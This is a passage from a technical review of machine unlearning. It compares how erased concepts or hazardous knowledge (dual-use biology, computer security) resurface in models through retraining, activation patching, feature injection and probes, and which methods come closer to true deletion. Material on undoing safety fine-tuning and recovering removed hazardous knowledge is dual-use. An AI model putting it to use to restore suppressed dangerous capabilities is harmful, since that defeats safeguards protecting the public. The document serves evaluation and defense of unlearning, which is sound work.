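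The penalty compares each step only with the one before, so it allows slow drift. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the penalty is 1 if an influence changes by 1 in a single step, but only 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 if it changes by 0.01 in each of 100 steps.

To test the method, Yang and colleagues made the models forget facts about celebrities, retrained them on part of the forget set and asked about the rest. They also retrained copies on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the celebrities. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that the models then answered correctly:

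| Unlearning method | Llama, 10% of forget set | Llama, 30% of forget set | Llama, general instructions | Qwen, 10% of forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.42 | 73.33 | 16.71 | 52.63 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 48.13 | 54.76 | 33.33 | 27.78 |
| RMU | 52.63 | 75.53 | 14.29 | 42.11 |
| NPO | 18.33 | 18.75 | 18.62 | 23.33 |
| SSIUU | 14.81 | 14.29 | 13.33 | 4.76 |

All the models start from 0% only because Yang and colleagues left out the questions that a model still answered correctly after unlearning. Each question had three options, so a model that guessed again at random would score about 33%. None of the Llama scores after training on general instructions is above that level, so they are poor evidence of recovery. The 68.42% after gradient ascent is well above 33%.

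The test sets were also small. The forget set was 5% of 664 questions, or about 33, before the exclusions. A score of 68.42% matches 13 correct answers out of 19, and 14.81% matches 4 out of 27. The difference between these two scores is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between SSIUU and NPO on Llama could easily be. Gradient ascent had reduced Llama's accuracy on other celebrity questions from 89% to 58%, so part of that model's recovery may be repair of this broader damage. With SSIUU, accuracy on those questions was still 85%.

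On questions about TOFU's invented authors, the score measured how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced. Randomly mismatched answers scored about 20%. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised the score on the rest from 19% to 49% after gradient ascent, from 14% to 88% after RMU and from 18% to 32% after SSIUU. SSIUU again had the smallest rise, which could reflect recovered knowledge or just practice in how TOFU's answers are phrased. Giving the same retraining to a model never trained on these authors would have shown which.

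### Putting the original's features back

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a bird.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used these features to test image classifiers that had unlearned one of ten classes. They picked out 20 features that marked birds in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. Switching these off in the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than one. They then fed the same bird picture to the original and the unlearned model, and changed each bird feature in the unlearned model to

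$$\hat h = h_{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{unl}})$$

where $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{unl}}$ are the feature's values in the two models. With $\alpha = 1$ this would copy the original value. They used $\alpha = 10$, so if the feature was 1.0 in the original and 0.2 in the unlearned model, it became 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2.

The rest of the unlearned model then processed the altered activity. At layer 10, this raised accuracy on birds above 80% for eight of the twelve methods. The table shows five of the twelve, including retraining without birds, which Jang and colleagues counted as a method:

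| Method | After unlearning | Restored at layer 8 | Restored at layer 9 | Restored at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| Retraining without birds | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Layer resetting (EU-K) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result for retraining is the most surprising, since retraining is supposed to be the standard for deletion. Jang and colleagues attribute it to pretraining. All the classifiers began as a network trained on ImageNet-21K, a large general collection of labelled pictures, and retraining restarted from that network rather than from scratch. The retrained classifier was never trained on the CIFAR-10 birds, but it could have learned what birds look like from ImageNet. In that case, like CommonCanvas with Mickey Mouse, it had already been trained on the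 concept it was supposed to lack.

The test may also supply the answer itself. The original model has already recognised the bird, so copying its bird features across at ten times the difference gives the unlearned model a very strong hint. The retrained classifier had never learned to attach the CIFAR-10 label "bird" to any picture, yet it gave that label to nearly every bird after the hint. Pretraining can explain why it had features for feathers and beaks, but not why it used the label. Perhaps the copied activity was so unlike the nine classes it had been trained on that the classifier chose the tenth by elimination.

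Layer resetting replaces some trained layers with fresh ones and trains those without the erased class. After this, the same intervention restored nothing (0%), so restoration depends on layers that can use the injected features. Jang and colleagues interpret the 0% as deletion, but if the reset layers come after the injection point, it shows only that those layers can't use bird features, and the earlier layers may still compute them.

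Adding features at a strength of 10 can also lower accuracy. With Bad-T, adding the bird features cut accuracy on birds from 9.5% to almost nothing. A failure to restore the class could therefore mean that the intervention changed the activity too much for the model to classify correctly. Repeating the test at several strengths, and on a network never trained on birds at any stage, would separate the two explanations for the retrained classifier.

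### The same test in image generators

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, adapted the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with six erasure methods and 13 concepts. They gave the original model pairs of prompts that described the same scene and differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog. Then they selected 30 features whose response to the concept had weakened after erasure. During generation they added to the erased model's activity $h$ a fixed direction $d$, built from the original's average response on those features:

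$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The direction was the same for every prompt and random seed, so, unlike in the classifier test, the original model did not provide new information for each picture. The test scenes were also not used to calculate the direction.

Erased models produced the concept in 40% of these pictures on average, compared with 2% when Shi and colleagues used random features and 4% when they used features of a different concept. These figures come from the better of two rules for choosing which layers to alter. Using the better result for each combination of concept and method, 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity met the group's standard for recovery, but only 14 of 39 involving artists' styles, copyrighted characters or logos did.

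The controls show that not every disturbance brings the cat back. They don't show that the erased model still stores the cat, because the added direction may itself supply it. In one check, the direction produced the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how much information remains after erasure. They don't compare the erased model with a generator that never learned the concept and is given the same direction.

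Some of the recovered pictures were also poor. After several methods had erased bicycles, the detector found one in every picture, but repeated bicycle frames had replaced the person the prompt asked for. Success rates were also lower in a stricter test, for which Shi and colleagues fixed the procedure in advance and generated new pictures. For cats erased with UCE, the success rate was 76% in the main experiment, but in the stricter test the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and none with random ones. Some of the earlier choices had been made after seeing test results, which may explain part of the drop. On FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator, the chosen features did only slightly better than random ones for English springer spaniels, with 11 of 48 pictures against 8 of 48.

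*TINA+* (2026) found that activity inside models erased with ESD formed separate clusters for four erased concepts, but only with starting noise optimised to bring each concept out.

### Activation patching with a never-trained model

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) used three versions of a small Llama model: a full model trained on all of TOFU, a retain model never trained on the authors to be forgotten, and an unlearned model made from the full one.

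Activation patching replaces part of one model's activity with another's during a calculation. Lee and colleagues gave all three models the same question, along with the correct answer. At one layer of the full model, they replaced the activity at the positions that predict the answer with the retain model's activity, let the remaining layers finish, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. Call this drop $\Delta_1$. They repeated the procedure with activity from the unlearned model, which gave a second drop, $\Delta_2$. The share of the knowledge erased at layer $l$ is then

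$$E_l = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{2,l}}{\Delta_{1,l}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where clip sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the unlearned model's activity harms the answer as much as the retain model's does, the score is 1. If it does no harm, the full model's later layers can still find the answer in it, and the score is 0. The Unlearning Depth Score averages these shares, giving more weight to layers with a larger $\Delta_1$.

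For one question, the answer was "historical fiction" and the unlearned model had learned to prefer "I don't know":

| Layer | Drop with retain model, $\Delta_1$ | Drop with unlearned model, $\Delta_2$ | Share erased, by patching | Share erased, by logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1 |
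| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

At layer 15, the retain model's activity cut the typical probability of each answer token to $e^{-1.713}$, or 18%, of its former level, while the unlearned model's activity cut it only to 65%. The score was 0.862 / 4.249 = 0.20 for the five layers together and 0.209 for all relevant layers, so about four-fifths of the knowledge was still usable.

A similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801, which would suggest that most of the knowledge was gone. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods decode the activity. The logit lens translates it into words with one fixed table of weights. If unlearning has rotated the activity, that table no longer fits, even though the knowledge is still there. Patching sends the activity through the full model's remaining layers, which can partly correct for the rotation.

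The measure also passed several checks. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. In about 97% of pairs with one model from each group, the model trained without the forget set scored higher. Models trained without a tenth, half or all of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00 respectively.

Lee and colleagues then scored 150 unlearned models made with eight methods. A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups of 30. They chose the best version of each method without using the depth score, and only two of the eight scored above 0.77. NPO scored 0.62, RMU 0.67, and a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" scored 0.25. In one model unlearned with that last method, yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, while every other type scored below 0.05. They suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of "yes" but is unrelated to a name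 or a book title.

The retain model deals with much of the problem in the two feature tests. This test also uses a model that can produce the answer, but the first drop shows how well that model answers when given activity from a model that was never trained on the answer. Patching can't detect everything a model stores, though. In the example above, replacing activity in the first few layers hardly affected the answer, presumably because the full model could still retrieve it in later layers from the unchanged question. The score leaves such layers out, so it doesn't measure what they store.

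Clipping also means that a model whose activity has turned to nonsense scores a perfect 1, even though it harms the answer more than the retain model does. UNDIAL had the highest depth score (0.87), so it had moved the model far from the original. But it scored only 0.09 on a test of whether outsiders could tell that the forgotten text had been in the training data, where 1 means the model is like the retain model, which was never trained on that text.

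TOFU's invented facts may be easier to remove than ordinary knowledge. A retain model rarely exists for ordinary knowledge, but Lee and colleagues found that $\Delta_2$ alone ranked the 150 models almost the same way as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). Developers could therefore compare methods without retraining, though they wouldn't know how close the best one came to deletion.

### A network with one known feature

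Nobody knows exactly how a real model represented a concept before it was erased. Samanta and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the sixteen features in their network themselves. In the main experiment, features A and B shared an axis and pushed the hidden activity in opposite directions along it. The researchers trained 100 such networks to suppress B's output while leaving the first layer unchanged.

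The detection score described earlier is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a random input containing B gets a higher output than a random input without B, with ties counting as half. In these 100 networks, restoring the bias on B's output partly restored detection. The average AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815, which means the networks ranked about four in five pairs correctly. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, they detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

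A small example shows why the cruder repair, replacing the suppressed sum with its absolute value, fails. Suppose that each unit of B adds 0.2 to the sum, each unit of A subtracts 0.2, and suppression has lowered the bias from 0 to −0.5:

| Input | Sum after suppression | Output after suppression | Output with absolute value | Output with bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
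| Neither | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A only | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Taking the absolute value raises the output for B more than restoring the bias does, but the output for B is then highest when the input contains only A. In the experiment, this repair had an AUROC of 0.159, much worse than guessing. Testing only inputs that contain B would not have revealed the problem, because both repairs had almost the same average squared error on those inputs (0.229 with the absolute value and 0.223 with the restored bias).

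Whether restoring the bias works also depends on the network. In a network with an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538, because training had changed the activity that reached the output. In a network that used GELU, a smoother function, instead of the one that cuts negative values to zero, suppression made B's output about twenty times smaller, but the output still separated the inputs almost as well as before (the AUROC was 0.853 before suppression and 0.851 after).

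### How other training can weaken a feature

Samanta and colleagues next took 30 networks with B already suppressed, allowed the first layer to change, and trained them with a loss that included only the other fifteen outputs. The strength with which B entered the hidden activity still fell from 0.2000 to 0.0025.

B weakened because it interfered with the other outputs. Its presence was independent of the other features, so it couldn't help to predict them, but it did disturb the activity they shared. In a simplified network where the rest stays fixed, the loss on the other outputs is

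$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^T H v$$

where $v$ is the direction in which B pushes the hidden activity, $\sigma_B^2$ is how much B varies, $n$ is the number of outputs and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. The second term can't be negative, so training shrinks any part of $v$ that the other outputs can feel. A part they can't feel costs nothing and stays as it was.

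To check this explanation, they repeated the training with B set to zero in every input. B then interfered with nothing, and its strength stayed at exactly 0.2000. Training on retained material can therefore help remove a feature, provided the feature appears in that material and interferes. Real concepts, though, are seldom independent of what the model has to keep. What a model has learned about dogs probably helps it draw wolves, so training on wolves might preserve the concept of dogs instead of weakening it.

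In tests with a linear probe, the training on the other outputs appeared to have deleted B. A probe is a small separate predictor trained to read something from a model's activity, and a linear one can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Its AUROC for B fell from 0.867 to 0.508. But a probe built from decision trees, which can combine activations in more flexible ways, still reached 0.718, about as high as in the earlier experiment where the first layer could change during suppression. The remaining signal was weak enough that adding random noise a tenth the size of the normal activity lowered the tree probe's score to 0.506. So the network still held some information about B, in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

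### What a guarantee against linear probes covers

Testing one linear probe doesn't show that every linear probe would fail. A mathematical result does, under a stated condition. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average activity is the same for every class:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every class } i$$

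Here $X$ is the activity and $Z$ is the class, for example whether a text mentions the concept. A linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on that class's average activity, so if the classes have equal average activity, the predictor's average output is the same for all of them. Variation around that average cannot reduce the expected loss if the loss is convex, as the usual losses for training classifiers are.

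Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the activity as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activity so that it varies equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that vary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the activity removes the concept's linear trace. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction when the concept is either present or absent.

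Removing one direction from a model's activations can leave a concept detectable. Suppose a single activation is always 0 when the concept is absent, and +1 or −1 equally often when it is present. The average activation is 0 in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove, and no linear probe can do better than a constant prediction. But a probe that squares the activation can detect the concept perfectly, because the square is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

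The guarantee covers the expected loss of a linear predictor, but not every use of a linear score. Ranking examples by the score can still give information about whether the concept is present, a limit that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes. Suppose the activation is 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the activation is 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth. The averages are again equal, but the activation is higher with the concept than without it 90% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.9.

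LEACE can also damage neighbouring features. Samanta and colleagues used it to erase feature B in networks where features A and B shared an axis. It reduced detection of B to chance, but the squared error on A rose from 0.020 to 0.044 because removing B's direction also removed A's.

LEACE edits a model's activations as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Without this edit, the model computes the concept as before. This report therefore counts LEACE as suppression, however thorough, unless someone builds its effect into the weights and shows that further training can't undo it. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a model trained with this edit in place might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

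Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe would do other damage unless one knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the model's activity could contain the concept in an encrypted form that no practical probe could read. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced some nonlinear probes to near-chance accuracy, but the concept became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions of the original data.

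### When a probe succeeds

A probe may therefore fail simply because it is too weak. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every probe tried fails, that is strong evidence that the information is absent, though further probes could still overturn this conclusion. In Samanta and colleagues' experiment, a second kind of probe found information that the first had missed.

A successful probe can also mislead, because a model may hold information that it never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network constructed to add three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the sum of all three, and a third holds the last number. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. The output copies only the 9. A probe can read the 5 perfectly, but changing the 5 would have no effect on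 the output.

Information found inside a model may be left over from earlier processing, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). If such information about a concept remains after erasure, it would still be evidence against deletion, because later training might use it. It would not show that the erased model can produce the concept without further training.

Belrose and colleagues found a similar mismatch in BERT, an older language model. Linear probes identified a word's part of speech most accurately from the earlier layers. But when they used LEACE to remove that information from one layer at a time, the model's predictions worsened most at layer 11, near the end. A model may therefore depend on a concept at a different layer from the one where a probe detects it most easily.

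Testing what a model loses when information is removed requires a control, because almost any change to a model's activity does some harm. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model did rely on parts of speech. A cruder removal method raised the error to 3.24, worse than predicting words from their frequency alone (2.90). Results from that method alone would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

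A probe may also learn something that merely correlates with the concept. *Representation in large language models* discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. They did badly on negated statements, even after training on other negated examples, so they had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training examples. Belinkov (2021) warns in the review *Probing Classifiers* that a complex probe may find features the network itself doesn't use.

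After Van Gogh's style has been erased from an image generator, a probe for that style might respond only to thick strokes and strong yellows, which a model never trained on his work could also represent. To measure how much of the style remains, researchers would have to train the same kind of probe on such a model and compare the scores.

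## Methods that aim at real removal

The surest way to keep a concept out of a model is never to train the model on it. Such a model has nothing to suppress, so it is also the standard for judging methods that remove a concept after training. Some of these methods come close to that standard, but often with much greater drawbacks than ordinary erasure.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

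In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filter first checks every document against a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then screens the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more of the terms, which loses some harmless biology but lets less dual-use material through.

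WMDP's biology questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test and showed no loss of ability outside biology.

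They then trained the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. The models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. In earlier studies, those safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The same amount of training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that its internal activity on hazardous text turns away from the original direction.

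Two further results show that a recovery test can easily mislead. When O'Brien and colleagues used 32 practice questions to adjust the filtered models' internal activity, the models became surprisingly good at the multiple-choice test but not at the other one. Training the models on deliberately false biology also often raised their scores. The models had hardly any knowledge to recover, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect they had learned shortcuts for answering such questions. In an erased model, either increase would have looked like the return of erased knowledge.

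The filter takes little compute, but it has to run before training, so a developer who wants to remove something from a finished model has to repeat the whole training run. The experiment also used modest models, trained only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from the data the filter leaves in.

### Copying a model's outputs into a new network

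If a never-trained model is the standard, one might train a finished model to imitate its outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how far this can go. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another only on the English. Then they trained the bilingual model to make the same predictions as the English-only one on text in both languages, using a loss of the form

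$$D = \sum_y p_{\mathrm{never}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{never}}(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible next tokens, $p_{\mathrm{never}}$ is the English-only model's prediction and $p_\theta$ that of the model in training. The loss is zero only when the two predictions are identical, and it fell almost to zero.

The bilingual model seemed from its outputs to have lost its Korean. But when both models were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only one. The same thing happened with a model that knew all four arithmetic operations and then learned to imitate one that could only add and subtract.

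A third network started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model in the same way. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Both imitators had learned to produce nearly the same outputs, so the head start must have come from the weights left over from the bilingual training. This is the clearest demonstration so far that matching the behaviour of a model never trained on certain data doesn't amount to deleting what that data taught.

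Lee, Foote and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then distilled the result into a fresh network. Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Because the student learns only from those outputs, it can't inherit knowledge that never affects them. In some cases, the student relearned the removed knowledge almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Layer resetting applies the same idea to a few layers.

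The result depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A method that pushes the model towards uniform guesses did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%, and the student trained from its teacher also resisted relearning better. A teacher that consistently ranks the right answer too low might also reveal that answer to the student.

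Distilling into a fresh network costs nearly as much as training one. A cheaper variant, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 that meets a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the network until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material. More damage gives more resistance but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of retraining on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

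UNDO's gain was smaller on a realistic model. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a released model with about two billion weights, after making the model unlearn WMDP's hazardous biology or computer security material. The model resisted relearning better than it did without UNDO, but it scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge, and other methods reached a similar balance between the two. They attribute this to too little repair, since the distillation text was only 0.015% of the size of the original training data. They had no Gemma trained without the hazardous material for comparison.

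This experiment also used $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, so the damage step only shrank every weight by a quarter. Like halving every weight in a linear network, this deletes nothing, so any deletion must have happened during the distillation that followed.

### Moving the weights further away

Most erasure methods leave the weights close to where they started. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this closeness explains why erased material returns. It uses small image classifiers, which are practical to retrain from scratch. In the main test, a classifier had to unlearn a tenth of its training pictures of airplanes, chosen because they were atypical. A classifier retrained without those pictures still recognised about half of them, so a classifier should also recognise about half of them after ideal erasure.

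Several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to around 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on only the retained pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. The retrained classifier stayed at about 50% after the same further training, so the retained pictures had not taught the classifiers to recognise the odd airplanes. The rise is therefore a case of concept resurgence. The test would have been of little use with typical airplanes, because a classifier would recognise those even if it had never trained on them.

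Their criterion for success is one that other relearning tests could adopt:

$$\mathrm{Acc}\bigl(T(\theta_u)\bigr) \le \mathrm{Acc}\bigl(T(\theta_{\mathrm{never}})\bigr)$$

where $T$ is the further training, $\theta_u$ the unlearned model, $\theta_{\mathrm{never}}$ the retrained one, and accuracy counts only forgotten pictures that $T$ leaves out. Under this rule, some recovery is acceptable if a never-trained model would improve just as much.

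Two properties predicted which methods resisted relearning: the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and whether the network kept working along a straight line between them. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that push the weights away from the original while preserving performance on the retained pictures. These resisted relearning significantly better than methods that change only outputs or internal activity. TAR, which trains a model against simulated relearning attempts, added no resistance. Unlearning still took substantial computation, running for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 300 for the original training.

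However, moving a model's weights a long way isn't enough to delete a concept. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights of 3 and 1 and outgoing weights of 2 and 5. For an input of 1, the output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. If the neurons swap places along with their connections, the output is still 11 and the network stores exactly what it did before. But the weights have moved by $\sqrt{4+4+9+9} \approx 5.1$, and halfway along the straight line between the old and new weights, the output is 2 × 3.5 + 2 × 3.5 = 14. The network has changed a lot by both measures. A suppressed model rearranged this way would relearn the concept exactly as fast as before.

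Later work on language models supports this. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the total distance the weights move does not distinguish selective unlearning from random changes or changes that damage retained knowledge. It predicted resistance more reliably, across several methods and model families, by measuring whether the changes fall on weights that matter for the forget set and spare those that matter for the retain set.

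### Changing the minor directions

Xiao and colleagues also choose carefully where to make changes, favouring the minor directions of internal activity, which relearning reverses slowly. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activity $h$ before calculating the unlearning loss:

$$P_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

The $v_k$ are the average direction and the main directions of variation, and $\langle h, v_k\rangle$ measures how much of the activity lies along each.

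For example, one of their losses, MLP Breaking, requires a layer's new output on hazardous text to be perpendicular to its old output. Suppose the old output was (10, 1), where the first number belongs to a dominant direction. A new output of (−0.1, 1) satisfies the loss, because 10 × (−0.1) + 1 × 1 = 0, even though the second number hasn't changed. With the dominant direction removed, the loss compares only the old and new second numbers, both 1, and isn't satisfied until the new one falls to zero or below.

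The experiments usually combine MCU with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that filters common directions out of each weight update. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on held-out questions after unlearning and again after 100 rounds of retraining on the other 80% of the questions. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Computer security | Biology | General knowledge after unlearning biology |
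|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 58.7 |
| With MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 60.3 |
| With CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 64.8 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.5 |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU adds little without CIR but is useful when combined with it. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), which trains a model so that small changes to its weights matter less, did better than MCU on computer security and worse on biology. These differences are small given that the tests used only about 40 held-out questions on computer security and 30 on biology.

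The control is more persuasive. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy on computer security returned to 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone. When they trained the model unlearned with CIR and MCU to reproduce the original's internal activity on the other 80% of the questions, accuracy on the held-out security questions rose only to 28.7%.

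This approach keeps nearly all of a model's general knowledge and doesn't require training a new network. But it wasn't compared with a model that had never been trained on the facts, and the relearning test may overstate how much it removes. According to Xiao and colleagues, the minor directions carry details specific to individual texts, so a fact might remain there even if it doesn't return when the model relearns others. Training both kinds of model on the held-out facts would show whether the unlearned model learns them faster than one that never saw them.

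*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) combined NPO with a technique intended to make harmful retraining less effective. With NPO alone, a model's accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 26% to 51% after three rounds of relearning, and to 63% with 60 relearning samples. With the added technique, it stayed at 26% after three rounds and reached 36% with 60 samples. This is useful protection for a model whose weights anyone can download. But slow relearning isn't evidence of deletion if the technique has only made learning harder, as apparently happened in Mandal and Gottwald's experiment with digits.

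### Comparing unlearned models with a retrained one

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made retraining practical by using language models with at most 1.7 billion weights and teaching them invented facts. Each model learned four facts to forget and four to keep. For comparison, they repeated the training without the four facts to forget. They did this with nine models and five random starts each, for a total of 45 cases.

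They sorted unlearning methods into two groups. Suppression methods, here gradient ascent and NPO, make the forgotten answers less probable. Restoration methods try to return the model to its earlier state, for instance by subtracting a task vector or by training it to predict the forgotten facts as it did before learning them. At similar levels of forgetting, the suppression methods ended about 5 to 7 nats from the retrained model, and the restoration methods about 2 to 4. A difference of one nat makes an answer about 2.7 times more or less probable. On TOFU, which comes with its own retrained model, the distances were 0.7 to 1.2 nats for suppression and about 0.1 for restoration.

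Gradient ascent and NPO did not match the retrained model's probabilities. They made the forgotten answers far less probable than the retrained model did, as their losses permit. The resulting models also gave probabilities close to 1 to the facts they were meant to keep, while the retrained model gave those facts lower probabilities.

However, Yang and Yeung then found a flaw in the distance itself, which used only the wordings that had appeared during training. When they tested new wordings, models that scored as adequate on this measure still retained much of the information they had supposedly forgotten. On average, the log-probability of the forgotten answers was 2.82 nats higher in these models than in a model that had never learned the facts, which makes the answers about 17 times as probable.

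The flaw also affects one of the restoration methods. Of the models produced by gradient ascent, NPO and training towards the earlier predictions, 77% to 87% failed the test with new wordings. Forgetting with task vectors was more consistent across wordings but damaged the retained facts. The same loss can therefore lower an answer's probability too much in some models and leave the answer recoverable in others, probably depending on the settings and the wording of the question. Classifying methods as suppression or restoration predicts closeness to the retrained model only on familiar wordings.

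For the new wordings, the test was whether the forgotten facts were easier for a model than invented facts it had never been taught, after adjusting for how hard each was before any teaching. The fully trained model failed in all 45 cases, and the retrained model passed in 44. Of 820 unlearned models, 322 passed, but only 28% of those (about 90 models, or 11% of the total) were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent, given how much retrained models vary. Each case had only four facts to forget, so the test can miss small amounts of remaining knowledge.

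Passing every output test still doesn't prove deletion. Yang and Yeung took the fully trained model and subtracted 10 from its scores for the answers it was meant to forget, which cuts their odds by a factor of about 22,000. This suppresses the answers but leaves all the knowledge in place. The model still passed the whole set of output tests in 12 of the 45 cases. They note that it would relearn the answers instantly.

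Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, describe a complete system with this property. The original model drafts a response, and the system compares how probable the original and the unlearned model find its words:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Bigl(\log p_{\mathrm{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\mathrm{unlearned}}(y_t)\Bigr)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $n$ the number of tokens. If the original model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives it 0.001, that word contributes $\log 500 \approx 6.2$. When the average is too high, the system rejects the draft and tries again with the rejected words blocked.

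The system's forgetting scores converge to those of a retrained model. Tiwary and colleagues present it as a way to give people evidence that a company has honoured their deletion request. But the model that writes the responses has not undergone any unlearning, so the scores show thorough suppression.

### Deletion and inability

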